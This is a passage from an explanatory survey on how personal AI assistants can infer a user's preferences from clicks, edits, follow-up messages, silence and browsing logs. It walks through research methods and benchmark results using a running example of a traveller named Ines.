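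Swapping results means sometimes showing people a worse list. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) avoids this by having a language model score how relevant each item is to each user, then comparing click rates across positions for items with the same score. The method is only as good as those scores. Clicks can also be less regular than the correction assumes. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used standard methods to estimate how often people looked at each position from a search engine's clicks. The estimates did not fall steadily down the list, perhaps because the data included invalid clicks and some results stood out visually. People may also click on the top result because they trust the ranking, which the basic correction ignores.

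*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a further problem, which is that some people read only the top of a list and others read all of it. If Ines looks at fifth place half the time, her 9 clicks correspond to a rate of 18%, and the first flight stays ahead after all. Using the average user's 30% would have led her assistant to the wrong order.

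Niu and colleagues simulated a million searches by ten groups of users with different reading habits. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, raw clicks scored 0.671. Correcting the clicks with average look rates, or how often users look at each place in the results, scored 0.677. Using the look rates of the group each click came from raised this to 0.690, although rarely examined places still produced very large weights. The researchers' own method, which averages the look rates of the people who make a given search, scored 0.706, close to the 0.713 of a program trained on human ratings. The corrected scores assume the look rates are known. When the researchers had to estimate the rates from the clicks, correction with average rates scored 0.659, below the 0.671 for raw clicks.

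Their model also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are relevant. That may be reasonable for web search, but a personal assistant is useful because people prefer different flights. The assistant could perhaps use look rates from users who read lists the way Ines does and estimate what she likes from her clicks alone, though that would still take many clicks.

### Accepted and ignored suggestions

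A suggestion saves effort, and the effort affects what acceptance shows. Suppose the assistant proposes a hotel in Lisbon, and finding a better one would take Ines twenty minutes. She will accept if

$$u(\text{suggested hotel}) \geq u(\text{best hotel she could find}) - \text{cost of searching}$$

Her acceptance shows that the hotel was good enough, but not that she likes it best. If she accepts the same chain five times on busy days, her choices reflect how busy she was as well as her taste in hotels. A rejection is more informative here, because she was willing to search for another hotel to avoid this one.

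Ignoring a suggestion is weaker evidence of dislike than declining it, because the user may not have looked at it. The look rates from the previous section therefore apply to notifications too. She may also have looked at a bad moment, or have already booked a room an hour earlier.

### From an edit to a written preference

An edit contains far more detail than a click. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced the idea of turning edits into written preferences that an assistant can use in later drafts. They called the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. Suppose Ines asks for an email telling her colleague João when she will arrive. CIPHER would handle it like this:

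1. It looks up the past requests most similar to this one, together with the preference it stored for each.
2. If it finds several preferences, a language model merges them into one description, such as "polite and complete".
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its input: "Dear Mr Duarte, I hope this message finds you well. I am writing to confirm…"
4. Ines changes it to "Hi João, I land at one. See you at two."
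5. CIPHER counts the smallest number of tokens that anyone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version. This number is the edit distance.
6. If the distance is above a threshold, the language model has to explain why she made the changes. It might answer "short and informal, uses first names".
7. CIPHER stores the explanation with the request, ready for the next similar email.

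If Ines changes little or nothing, CIPHER skips the explanation step and stores the description of her preferences that it used for the draft. If the model had to explain why she made no edits, it would infer that she has no preference, when the draft may have already matched it. But this rule also counts an email she sent without reading as confirmation of the description.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4, who had different hidden preferences for different kinds of text. The best versions reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Assistants that were given the hidden preferences had only a fifth of CIPHER's edit distance in both tasks. Two simpler methods that learned one preference for all texts produced worse summaries than the assistant that learned nothing. An instruction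 to write for small children, for instance, is unsuitable for notes on a scientific paper.

A small test with people gave similar results. Seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73% of pairs. Three other people edited summaries to fit a preference they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with knowledge of that preference. Nobody edited to suit their own taste, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for ordinary users.

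CIPHER assumes that every edit reflects a preference, but some edits only correct facts. If Ines changes "Friday" to "Monday" because the meeting has moved, the explanation "prefers Mondays" fits the edit but is false. The assistant can catch some of these cases by checking the edit against her calendar.

An assistant can also generalise too far from a sensible edit. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for organising seminars that turns a user's edits and decisions into written policies and email templates. In the paper's walkthrough, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, the organiser agrees, and the assistant adds a rule that allows Zoom for any speaker who asks, though the organiser might have wanted to make an exception for one person. Users can at least see these policies, and they approve the assistant's plans before it acts. In a two-day study, ten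 participants became more comfortable delegating to it but still wanted control over unusual cases.

### An edit as demonstration, preference and cost

CIPHER leaves the language model unchanged and stores only text. With enough edits, a company could instead train the model on them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, January 2026) analyzes three ways to do this. One uses Ines's version of the email as a demonstration of what to write. Another uses it as a preference, because she chose it over the draft. The third uses the edit distance as a penalty, which the assistant should learn to keep low.

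Treating edits as demonstrations means training the model to produce the edited text. Misra and colleagues prove that the resulting assistant falls short of the ideal one by at most

$$\epsilon + O\big((1-\gamma)\,D\big)$$

More data shrinks $\epsilon$ but not the second term. $D$ measures how far the original assistant is from the ideal one, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability, across situations, that a single edit by the user produces the ideal text. If Ines always rewrites an email until it is right, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the second term almost disappears. If she only fixes the worst sentence, the assistant may learn to write half-corrected emails.

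Treating edits as preferences avoids this, because a half-corrected email is still better than the draft. The guarantee for this method has no leftover term, but it needs drafts varied enough to compare different ways of writing. It also needs users to edit according to a "balance equation":

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$ in context $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal assistant. If the ideal assistant would write "Hi João" nine times as often as "Dear Mr Duarte", Ines must be nine times as likely to change "Dear Mr Duarte" to "Hi João" as the reverse. Real people could easily break this rule. Deleting a paragraph is much faster than writing one, so Ines may often shorten long drafts and rarely lengthen short ones, even if she likes both equally. An assistant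 that relied on the equation would conclude that she prefers short emails.

An assistant can learn from edits without the balance equation by learning to predict the edit distance of a draft and then writing drafts with a low predicted distance. The proof requires that edit distances follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and that the original assistant sometimes produced the kind of text an ideal one would. In practice, edit distance can also be a poor measure of how much a mistake matters. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" has a distance of about one token and rephrasing a greeting may have a distance of ten, but only the wrong day would make João miss the meeting.

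None of the three methods is best in all conditions, so Misra and colleagues combined them in two ways. "Early ensembling" trains one model on demonstrations and preferences together. "Late ensembling", their main proposal, trains several models separately and then learns during use which one's output needs the least editing. It mostly picks the model with the lowest average edit distance so far, but also tries models it has used less often.

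They tested the methods on Gao and colleagues' two tasks with simulated users. During training, a thorough user applied all her preferences in each edit, while a partial user applied a random selection. The user in the final test was always thorough. The figures give the edit distance relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
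|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, learning from demonstrations did worse when the user made only partial edits, most clearly for summaries. Late ensembling was not the best method in any column, but it was never more than 0.08 behind the best, whereas early ensembling was 0.15 behind in one case. On Misra and colleagues' own measure of the worst shortfall, the two were nearly equal, at 0.159 and 0.161. Late ensembling is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit. The researchers did not run the cost method, which they found hard to implement, so they used edit distance only to choose between models trained on the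 other two kinds of evidence.

### Follow-up messages

Users of chat assistants often ask for changes instead of editing the text themselves. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% asked again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, and 5% repeated the request without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so an assistant that learned only from praise would have very little data.

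In the first of the two methods, a language model rewrites the unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up and a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. The original and the rewrite form a training pair, with the rewrite marked as preferred. A reward model, which scores how well a reply is likely to please, removes pairs in which the rewrite scores lower than the original, and another filter removes other low-quality pairs.

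Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The Llama model's overall win rate rose from 32.5% to 54.9% when it could also use a summary of the user's preferences. In a separate study, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

Another model, trained on rewrites that ignored the user's follow-ups, had a win rate of 47.3%. The content of the follow-ups therefore added about eight percentage points, and the rest of the gain came from training on new replies and from the user summaries.

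A follow-up often makes sense only next to the reply it responds to. For *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experienced ChatGPT users and collected 1,445 of their prompts. One participant had asked the chatbot to make "this" simple enough for a primary school student, which means little without the previous answer. Participants also thought a request was worth saving only if it reliably produced good results. An assistant that stores every request as a preference would keep the failed attempts along with the one that worked.

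### Do follow-ups make replies better?

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, learn from follow-ups without writing any preference down. While a language model composes a reply, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. UPSHIFT compares these numbers for the first reply in a conversation, $h_{s,0}$, and a reply after feedback, $h_{s,T}$. It averages the differences over all $S$ of a user's conversations:

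$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_{s,T} - h_{s,0}\right)$$

When the user asks something new, the software adds a small multiple of $v_u$ to the model's internal numbers. If Ines usually asks for shorter answers, this should make the first answer shorter.

The researchers simulated 40 users based on public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations of four rounds. They tested the method on ten new topics per user, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging which replies each user would prefer. The best version raised the Elo rating, a measure also used to rank chess players, from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger Qwen3-32B. With gaps of this size, the higher-rated version would win about four out of five direct comparisons.

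UPSHIFT rests on the assumption that a user's interventions raise her satisfaction on average. If $R_u$ is her satisfaction with a reply to her original request $x_0$, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the replies before and after her feedback, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_u(Y_t, x_0) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x_0)\right] > 0$$

The assumption that follow-ups improve the reply on average can hold even if some make it worse. If 60% of follow-ups improve the reply by one point and 40% make it worse by one point, the average gain is 0.2 points. A single conversation would still be poor evidence of what the user wants.

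Wang and colleagues' results support it only indirectly. Subtracting $v_u$ instead of adding it lowered the rating by about 240 points for the smaller model and 282 for the larger, so the average change pointed towards replies the judge favoured. But the simulated users and the judge worked from the same profiles, and nobody measured a real person's satisfaction before and after a follow-up.

In Jin and colleagues' data from real conversations, the effect appears to be positive but small. Training on rewrites based on follow-ups improved the win rate by only 2.5 points without filtering, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. Part of the problem may be that they replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so some complaints may refer to faults that the new replies don't have. Even so, an assistant should check whether a revision helped before it learns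 from the request.

Even if the assumption is true, it may not be enough. Suppose Ines asks for shorter emails to colleagues and longer ones to clients. Every revision pleases her, but the changes cancel out in the average, so $v_u$ contains nothing about length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction cannot represent preferences that depend on the task.

Not everything in $v_u$ is personal. In a check on five users, a user's own direction beat other users' directions by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger. Because total gains were roughly 250 points, these differences suggest that much of the improvement came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted.

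Researchers could directly test whether feedback improves replies by showing real users the replies from before and after their feedback, in random order, and asking which better answers the original request. They should include a third, new reply that the model generates without the feedback, since a second attempt may be better regardless.

### No reaction

Ines's silence is a choice only if she knew she could object. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a person who watches the robot and leaves it running gives some evidence that she approves. She would give none if she were in another room.

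An assistant can calculate how much evidence silence provides if it knows how often the user reads its notifications. Suppose it reserves an aisle seat, notifies Ines, and hears nothing. It initially put the probability that she likes aisle seats at 50%. If she dislikes them and reads the notification, she objects 80% of the time, and if she likes them she never objects. Her silence raises the probability that she likes aisle seats to 78% if she reads 90% of notifications, but only to 57% if she reads 30%.

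Many conversations end after the first reply, and the user may have left satisfied or given up. Jin and colleagues' second method uses the requests from these conversations without determining which happened. It generates 64 possible replies to each of these requests and has a reward model pick the best and the worst, given a summary of the user's earlier conversations. The assistant can then train on the request, but it learns about the user from her earlier conversations and the reward model, not from her silence.

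Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate reliability $\beta$ for each kind of feedback, so an assistant can give a careful edit more weight than a stray click. The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given the user's preferences, and they often aren't. On a rushed afternoon, Ines might accept a hotel, send two drafts unchanged and ignore a question about seats. An assistant that multiplied these probabilities would treat the four signals as independent evidence of approval, even though they all came from her being in a hurry.

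## Inferring preferences from a behaviour log with a language model

When Ines books a flight in her browser, the assistant can record something like this:

| Time | Page | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Airline home page | Clicks "Accept cookies" |
| 09:14:11 | Airline home page | Types "Lisbon" |
| 09:14:19 | Search results | Clicks "Nonstop only" |
| 09:14:31 | Search results | Clicks "Sort by price" |
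| 09:14:40 | Search results | Clicks "Select" next to the 10:05 flight |

No line contains an explicit preference, and a year of browsing produces thousands of lines like these. To infer "prefers direct flights" from the log, the assistant has to find the relevant lines, identify what they have in common across trips, and record that in a form it can use for the next booking.

### How PACMEM turns a log into preferences

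Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, tested whether web agents, which are language models that operate a browser, can use a person's browsing log to complete vague requests. They also proposed a method for doing so, PACMEM. Applied to Ines, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the log and cuts it wherever she turns to a different activity, such as from flights to the news.
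2. PACMEM joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same goal, since Ines may compare flights before lunch and pay afterwards. It converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and joins two pieces if their embeddings are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.75, where 1 is the maximum). A language model decides the other cases.
3. The model writes up each resulting episode with a title, times, page addresses and actions. PACMEM stores these as "factual memories".
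4. PACMEM links any two episodes with a similarity above 0.5. Episodes that are connected, directly or through other episodes, form a cluster. Her trips to Lisbon, Frankfurt and Milan might form one.
5. The model reads each cluster and describes the pattern in it, such as "filters for direct flights, then sorts by price". This is a "preference memory".
6. When Ines asks for a flight to Vienna, PACMEM retrieves the six factual memories and six preference memories closest to her request. A language model scores each one from 0 to 10 for relevance and usefulness, and PACMEM drops those below 5. The web agent receives at most three episodes and four preferences.

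The clustering step can group dissimilar episodes because links form chains. A business flight may resemble a holiday flight, which resembles a holiday hotel search, so all three end up in one cluster and the model has to find a pattern in episodes that have little in common. A stricter similarity threshold would avoid this but could leave many episodes in clusters of their own, with no pattern to describe.

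Two earlier methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, also store lessons from past sessions, but they were designed to help agents navigate websites. From Ines's bookings they might keep "open the filter menu and choose the number of stops" but not the number she chose. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the user always read articles in the same category of a company blog, but AWM's memory of these visits had an empty slot in place of the category.

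Agents using Qwen3.6-27B completed 53.6% of single-website preference tasks with PACMEM, 46.5% with ReasoningBank and 28.0% with AWM. PACMEM's score fell to 25.4% on tasks that spanned two or three websites.

### Why counting is not enough

Each simulated user in PersonaTrail repeats the same preference over several sessions, so counting actions might be enough to infer it. Yang and colleagues tested this with a simple program that took the request and the user's whole log and returned the most frequent action as the inferred preference. They then gave the program two kinds of help and compared it with a language model that had neither.

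| Method | Help | Correct, one website | Correct, several websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent action | None | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Most frequent action | The relevant sessions | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Most frequent action | The relevant sessions and the type of preference | 86.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 61.9% | 67.0% |

Counting clicks across the whole log fails to identify preferences because people click on search buttons, menus and cookie banners more than on anything that expresses a taste. These clicks are often still the most frequent when the program sees only the relevant sessions. A user can also have several recurring preferences on the same website. One simulated user regularly picks mystery films and films rated above 6, and the program can't tell from the counts which of the two a request refers to.

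Once the question is known to be about genre, the program mostly has to count genres, so the hard step is working out what the request leaves open and which actions are relevant to it. Knowing the type of preference also lets the program ignore the cookie banners, so the rise to 86.0% comes from two kinds of help. The language model had to do all of this itself and still got more than 60% right.

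An assistant could handle this step explicitly by first listing the open decisions, then searching the log for evidence on each one. For Ines's flight, the decisions might be the departure time, number of stops, seat and luggage.

Current agents often miss some of these decisions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on vague requests in a simulated iPhone and examined the failures of two of them. Sometimes an agent recognised that a choice depended on the user but drew the wrong conclusion from the history. In other cases it never noticed that there was a choice to make. An agent that failed to notice the choice of seat might leave Ines in the one the airline had preselected, even with fifty aisle seats in her log.

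### Raw log, written profile or selected memories

PACMEM is a compromise between searching the raw log and condensing it into one profile, since it stores written preferences alongside dated episodes.

Yang and colleagues compared these options, again with Qwen3.6-27B. Besides preference tasks, they included requests to return to a particular page, such as the recipe the user looked at last Tuesday. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed:

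| What the agent receives | Preference, one website | Preference, several websites | Past page, one website |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Passages retrieved from the raw log | 46.4 | 10.3 | 20.8 |
| One written profile | 42.1 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| PACMEM's memories | 53.6 | 25.4 | 64.8 |
| The right raw sessions, chosen by the researchers | 84.5 | 27.1 | 61.3 |

The profile does badly on past pages because it leaves out individual visits and their dates. With the raw log, the agent has to interpret clicks while operating a website. On past pages, the agent did better with PACMEM than with even the right raw sessions, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck there is how the assistant represents the history, rather than retrieval.

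On one website's preference tasks, however, an agent given the right raw sessions beat PACMEM by 31 points, and by 12 points when the underlying model was Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that has the right sessions can apparently work out the preference quite well, so finding those sessions still matters a lot.

A language model may not need many events from the log to infer a user's preferences. In iPrefBench, Qwen3.8-27B was tested on choices that the user's history could settle. It got about 35% of them right without seeing any history, presumably through defaults and lucky guesses, and 63% right with the 50 events most relevant to the request. The full log of 3,051 events brought no further gain.

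The best form of history also depends on what the assistant has to predict. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used real records from 2,000 wallets, or trading accounts, on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in the outcomes of events such as elections. Language models had to predict which side of a market a wallet would end up on and how much of its holding would be on that side (its "confidence"). In a separate test, they predicted whether the wallet's next trade would be a purchase or a sale.

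Averaged over the eleven models, with a single baseline figure for no history, the results were:

| What the model receives | Final side correct | Average error in confidence (0 to 1) | Next trade correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 53.1% | 0.34 | 52.9% |
| The wallet's recent history | 66.4% | 0.22 | 66.1% |
| A written profile of the wallet | 67.4% | 0.13 | 63.5% |
| Records from other wallets | 66.7% | 0.22 | 60.6% |

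Profiles did best on final positions. They led by only one point in choosing the side, but they cut the error in confidence by about 40% compared with recent history. Recent history did best on the next trade. On that task, GPT-5.4, the most accurate model on both tasks, was right 75.4% of the time with recent history, 69.1% with a profile and 68.9% with other wallets' records.

A final position is the sum of many trades, so a summary of the trader's general habits helps to predict it. The next trade depends more on what the trader has just done. Similarly, Ines's assistant may learn from a profile which seat she likes, but it needs the recent log to know that she has booked a flight to Lisbon and hasn't yet booked her return.

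Predictions of the final side improved sharply with a modest amount of history and then levelled off, while predictions of the next trade from the wallet's own history kept improving as that history grew. A randomly chosen profile did worse than a properly selected one on both tasks, so the benefit did not come from the extra text alone.

These records come from real decisions with money at stake, but they are an imperfect guide to preferences. A trader who buys shares in a candidate's victory may expect that candidate to win without wanting it. Several people can also share one wallet, or a program can trade from it. Yang and colleagues excluded records after December 2025 because trading volume then rose sharply, plausibly through automation.

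### Errors of inference, selection and execution

An assistant that books the wrong flight may have misread Ines's history, applied the wrong one of her preferences, or known what she wanted but clicked the wrong button. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) helps to tell these errors apart with 480 tasks on copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map site. In a typical task, the assistant must work out how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, and the right answer depends on whether the user drives, walks or cycles. Half the tasks depend on two preferences.

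Ten simulated users each have twelve preferences, with one recorded browsing session per preference. Two people unconnected to the project looked at 60 of these sessions and identified the hidden preference in 85.83% of cases on average. The sessions therefore usually contain enough evidence for a careful reader to identify the preference.

The researchers' agent, AdaptiveAgent, first finds the two sessions whose screenshots best match the request. A small model, GPT-5 nano, looks at these screenshots and writes down the preference, which a larger model then uses to carry out the task. Shin and colleagues tried six larger models. They also ran each of them without history, with the user's full list of preferences, and with only what the task required. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed:

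| Model | No history | Browsing history | Full profile | Only the relevant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.71 | 15.62 | 68.33 | 82.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.17 | 15.00 | 56.04 | 72.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.96 | 12.71 | 51.04 | 71.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.92 | 11.67 | 41.87 | 62.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.96 | 11.04 | 46.46 | 66.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.29 | 10.42 | 25.21 | 40.83 |

The differences between the columns give a rough breakdown of the errors. Out of 100 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro fails about 17 even when given the relevant preference (execution errors). It fails another 15 when it must pick that preference from the full profile (selection errors), and 53 more when it has only the browsing history (inference errors). With only the history, it completes about 16 tasks.

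One selection error was a case of over-personalisation. An agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but it also sorted the products in the user's favourite order, which changed the result. Execution errors included clicking with no effect, moving repeatedly between the same pages, and continuing after finding the answer.

Most of the inference errors occurred after the agents had found the right session. The search step found it for 71.9% of tasks, but the agents' behaviour matched the user's preference in only 22.5% to 29.8%. On single-preference tasks, agents matched the user's location 75% of the time and phone model 70% of the time. They matched product-filtering preferences only 3.3% of the time, although the search step had found the right session for 75% of those tasks. Locations and phone models appear as text on the screen, but filtering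 is a user action, and the agents often mistook it for sorting.

Matching a user's preference is weak evidence that an agent inferred it. In one category of tasks, the preference is whether the user saves products to a wish list or puts them in the shopping cart. The search step found the right session for only 5% of these tasks, but agents matched the preference 63.3% of the time. With two options, they could have guessed right about half the time.

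The subtraction also does not fully separate the three kinds of error. When researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the relevant preference, it completed 82.92% of tasks. When its behaviour showed that it had correctly inferred the preference from the history, it completed only 47.37%. If execution were a separate step, these figures should be close. Perhaps the inferred preferences were vague or mixed with irrelevant ones, so poor inference may have caused some failures that look like poor execution.

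Comparing the 85.83% for people with the 15.62% for the best agent is unfair because people saw a session that contained the preference and only had to name it, while the agent had to find the session, read it and complete a new task. AdaptiveAgent also depends on a small model to read the screenshots, and a stronger one might do better.

The small benefit from history seems to depend on the history being the user's own. When Shin and colleagues swapped the histories of users with opposing preferences, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, about the same as with no history.

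None of these six models is still among the strongest, and newer ones do better on a related test, iPrefBench. Claude Opus 5 got 76.3% of its history-based choices right and carried out 91.6% of the required actions. It got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks, partly because more than half of the tasks also required details that the agent could get only by asking. These scores aren't directly comparable with AdaptArena's, because Ning and colleagues gave agents the entire history as text, so the agents didn't have to search through screenshots, and all 130 tasks concern one simulated person. Still, the scores suggest that models can infer preferences from a log better than the 15.62% figure implies.

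### What synthetic histories can and cannot show

PersonaTrail, AdaptArena and iPrefBench all use invented users. For AdaptArena, researchers gave a language model an instruction such as "I prefer driving", let it use the map website, and kept the recording without the instruction. Because researchers choose the preferences themselves, they know the right answers, so they can measure each kind of error and swap two users' histories. Inventing users also avoids collecting anyone's private browsing.

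Such histories can resemble real ones on the surface. Yang and colleagues compared PersonaTrail with 443,652 sessions from real online shoppers, excluding single-click visits. The typical session had nine events in PersonaTrail and eight in the real data. People returned to an earlier page in 73.4% of PersonaTrail sessions and 71.1% of real ones. The comparison covers how people browse, but not the reasons for their choices.

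In these datasets, nearly every relevant choice expresses a preference. PersonaTrail gives each user one fixed preference of each kind per website and discards sessions in which the preference isn't visible. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, iPrefBench changed the history to make it clearer. A real log would also contain flights Ines booked for her father, fares her employer insisted on, and seats she picked without caring which she got. A high score on a synthetic history therefore can't show that an assistant would recognise these cases, or report that it had found no preference. A low score is more informative, since an assistant that misreads clear evidence will probably struggle with mixed evidence too. PersonaTrail and AdaptArena also leave out changes in preferences over time.

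In *JARVIS-Bench*, a more realistic test, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to log their days for four to six weeks and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their everyday preferences. Language models then predicted the answers. Averaged over 54 models, accuracy was 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. Adding a profile to the log raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. The log seems to matter more than the profile, but nobody tested the profile alone, and the log probably already contained some of the same information.

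The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. The highest score overall was 73.2%, which GPT-6 Astra reached when given the log, the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. An assistant would not normally have such a summary, so 73.2% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of how well an assistant would do in practice.

About half the events in these logs are also synthetic. The researchers added them to fill gaps, and planted clues in them based on the same survey answers that the models had to predict. When they tested four of the models without the synthetic events, accuracy with the log fell by 2 to 11 points. The log had raised accuracy by only about 12 points on average, so for some models the planted clues may account for much of the benefit.

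### From preferences to motives

The description "prefers direct flights" doesn't explain why Ines prefers them. A flight with a four-hour stop might suit her if she worries about missing a connection, but it won't if she wants to be home for dinner. An assistant that knew her reason could handle trips that her log doesn't cover.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer such motives from screenshots of people's computers in *Behavior Latticing*. A language model first describes what the person did. It then looks for observations from the same day that repeat or contradict each other, and proposes a motive that would explain them. Finally, it compares the motives from different days in the same way. One observation can support several motives, whereas PACMEM puts each episode in a single cluster. If Ines books a direct flight, checks the train times twice and packs the night before,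 the model might conclude that she worries about being late. The flight booking could also support a conclusion about her family life.

Nine participants rated 174 statements about themselves, some from this method and some from an existing one that mostly reports facts and habits. On a scale from −3 to 3, the inferred motives scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the other statements. They scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop in accuracy.

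Participants' agreement is also weak evidence that an inferred motive is correct, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate even when they would fit almost anyone. Showing participants some motives inferred from another person's screen would help measure this effect.

Some of the inferred motives were clearly inaccurate. The system inferred that one participant's cooking with friends was in harmful tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but disagreed that this was a problem. Another participant found that several statements misrepresented her because the system had only recorded her activity during spring break. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the same behaviour fits many accounts of what a person wants. A few days of screenshots don't narrow them down much, so an assistant should treat an inferred motive as a hypothesis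 and keep the observations it was based on.

In a second study, twelve people rated 140 actions that an AI agent offered to take for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, and actions based only on the task scored 3.84. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For example, when a student was preparing a research presentation, the agent without access to her inferred motives proposed an outline. The agent with access to them proposed a list of questions her committee might ask, because she seemed to use AI to cope with the pressure she felt about gaps in her knowledge.

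*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, Coco, that watches the screen, guesses what the user is currently trying to do, and decides whether to offer help. Coco revises its own written instructions based on whether the user accepts or dismisses its offers, and on signs that it missed a chance to help, such as the user repeating the same operation. When one of the researchers used Coco for a week, it first learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the end of the week, it had learned to offer help filling a gap in a text but to stay silent while the user worked in material that was already checked.

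Feedback of this kind can be more useful than even a correct profile. Shao and colleagues tested Coco on four simulated users with different attitudes to help. They measured its timing with the F1 score, which is 1 if an assistant offers help exactly when the user wants it. The model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.19 on its own, 0.39 with the true description of each user, and 0.48 after learning from feedback. With a description such as "only wants help when stuck", the model must still infer what being stuck looks like on a screen. The false-alarm rate rose along with the score, from 5% to 25%. For one of the four users, the true description worked better than feedback.

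Ten people then used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The researchers calculated it as

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{2A + R + M}$$

where $A$ is the number of suggestions the user liked, $R$ the number she rejected or dismissed, and $M$ the number of times she asked for help while Coco was silent. The score can therefore rise simply because people ask for help less often. With five liked suggestions, five rejected ones and ten requests, it is 0.40. If the user makes only two requests the following day and nothing else changes, it rises to 0.59. The study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn. On the first day, six of the ten participants received no suggestion they found helpful, and all six did later in the week. Fewer requests can't explain that, although more frequent suggestions might.

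## Task similarity: which past situations bear on the present one

When Ines asks for a flight to Vienna, PACMEM retrieves the memories closest in meaning to her request. This helps only if situations that are similar in meaning also call for the same choice. Her work trips and her family holiday both involve travel, but they call for different choices. On a work trip she may want a hotel near the office and a flight home the same evening, which would not suit a two-week beach holiday.

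Two situations should therefore count as similar for a given preference if that preference should apply to both. The work trip and the holiday can be similar for choosing seats but different for choosing hotels. Situations on unrelated topics can also be similar. If Ines hates getting up early, that matters when booking both flights and dentist's appointments.

| Past situation | Present situation | Preference that may carry over | Preference that probably doesn't |
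|---|---|---|---|
| Work trip to Frankfurt | Family holiday | Aisle seat | Hotel near the office |
| Flight to Milan | Dentist's appointment | No early starts | No stops on the way |
| Email to João | Email to a client | Short sentences | First names |

An assistant that judges similarity by topic can rely on irrelevant past choices and overlook relevant ones. It might book the family into a business hotel, and it would ignore years of the user's flight times when scheduling a dentist appointment.

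### Learning similarity from past actions

Maes and Kozierok built their mail and calendar agents on a nearest-neighbour method. To predict what the user will do, the agent finds the past situations most like the present one and looks at what she did then. Kozierok and Maes (1993), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described the calendar agent in more detail. For Ines's mail, the method would work like this:

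1. The agent stores each situation together with the action she took. A situation is a list of features, such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether she has replied. Programmers choose the features by hand. The calendar agent had 32, which described the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule that day and week.
2. The agent works out how far apart two values of a feature are from what Ines did in each case. Two senders are close if she has usually treated their messages the same way, even if they have nothing else in common.
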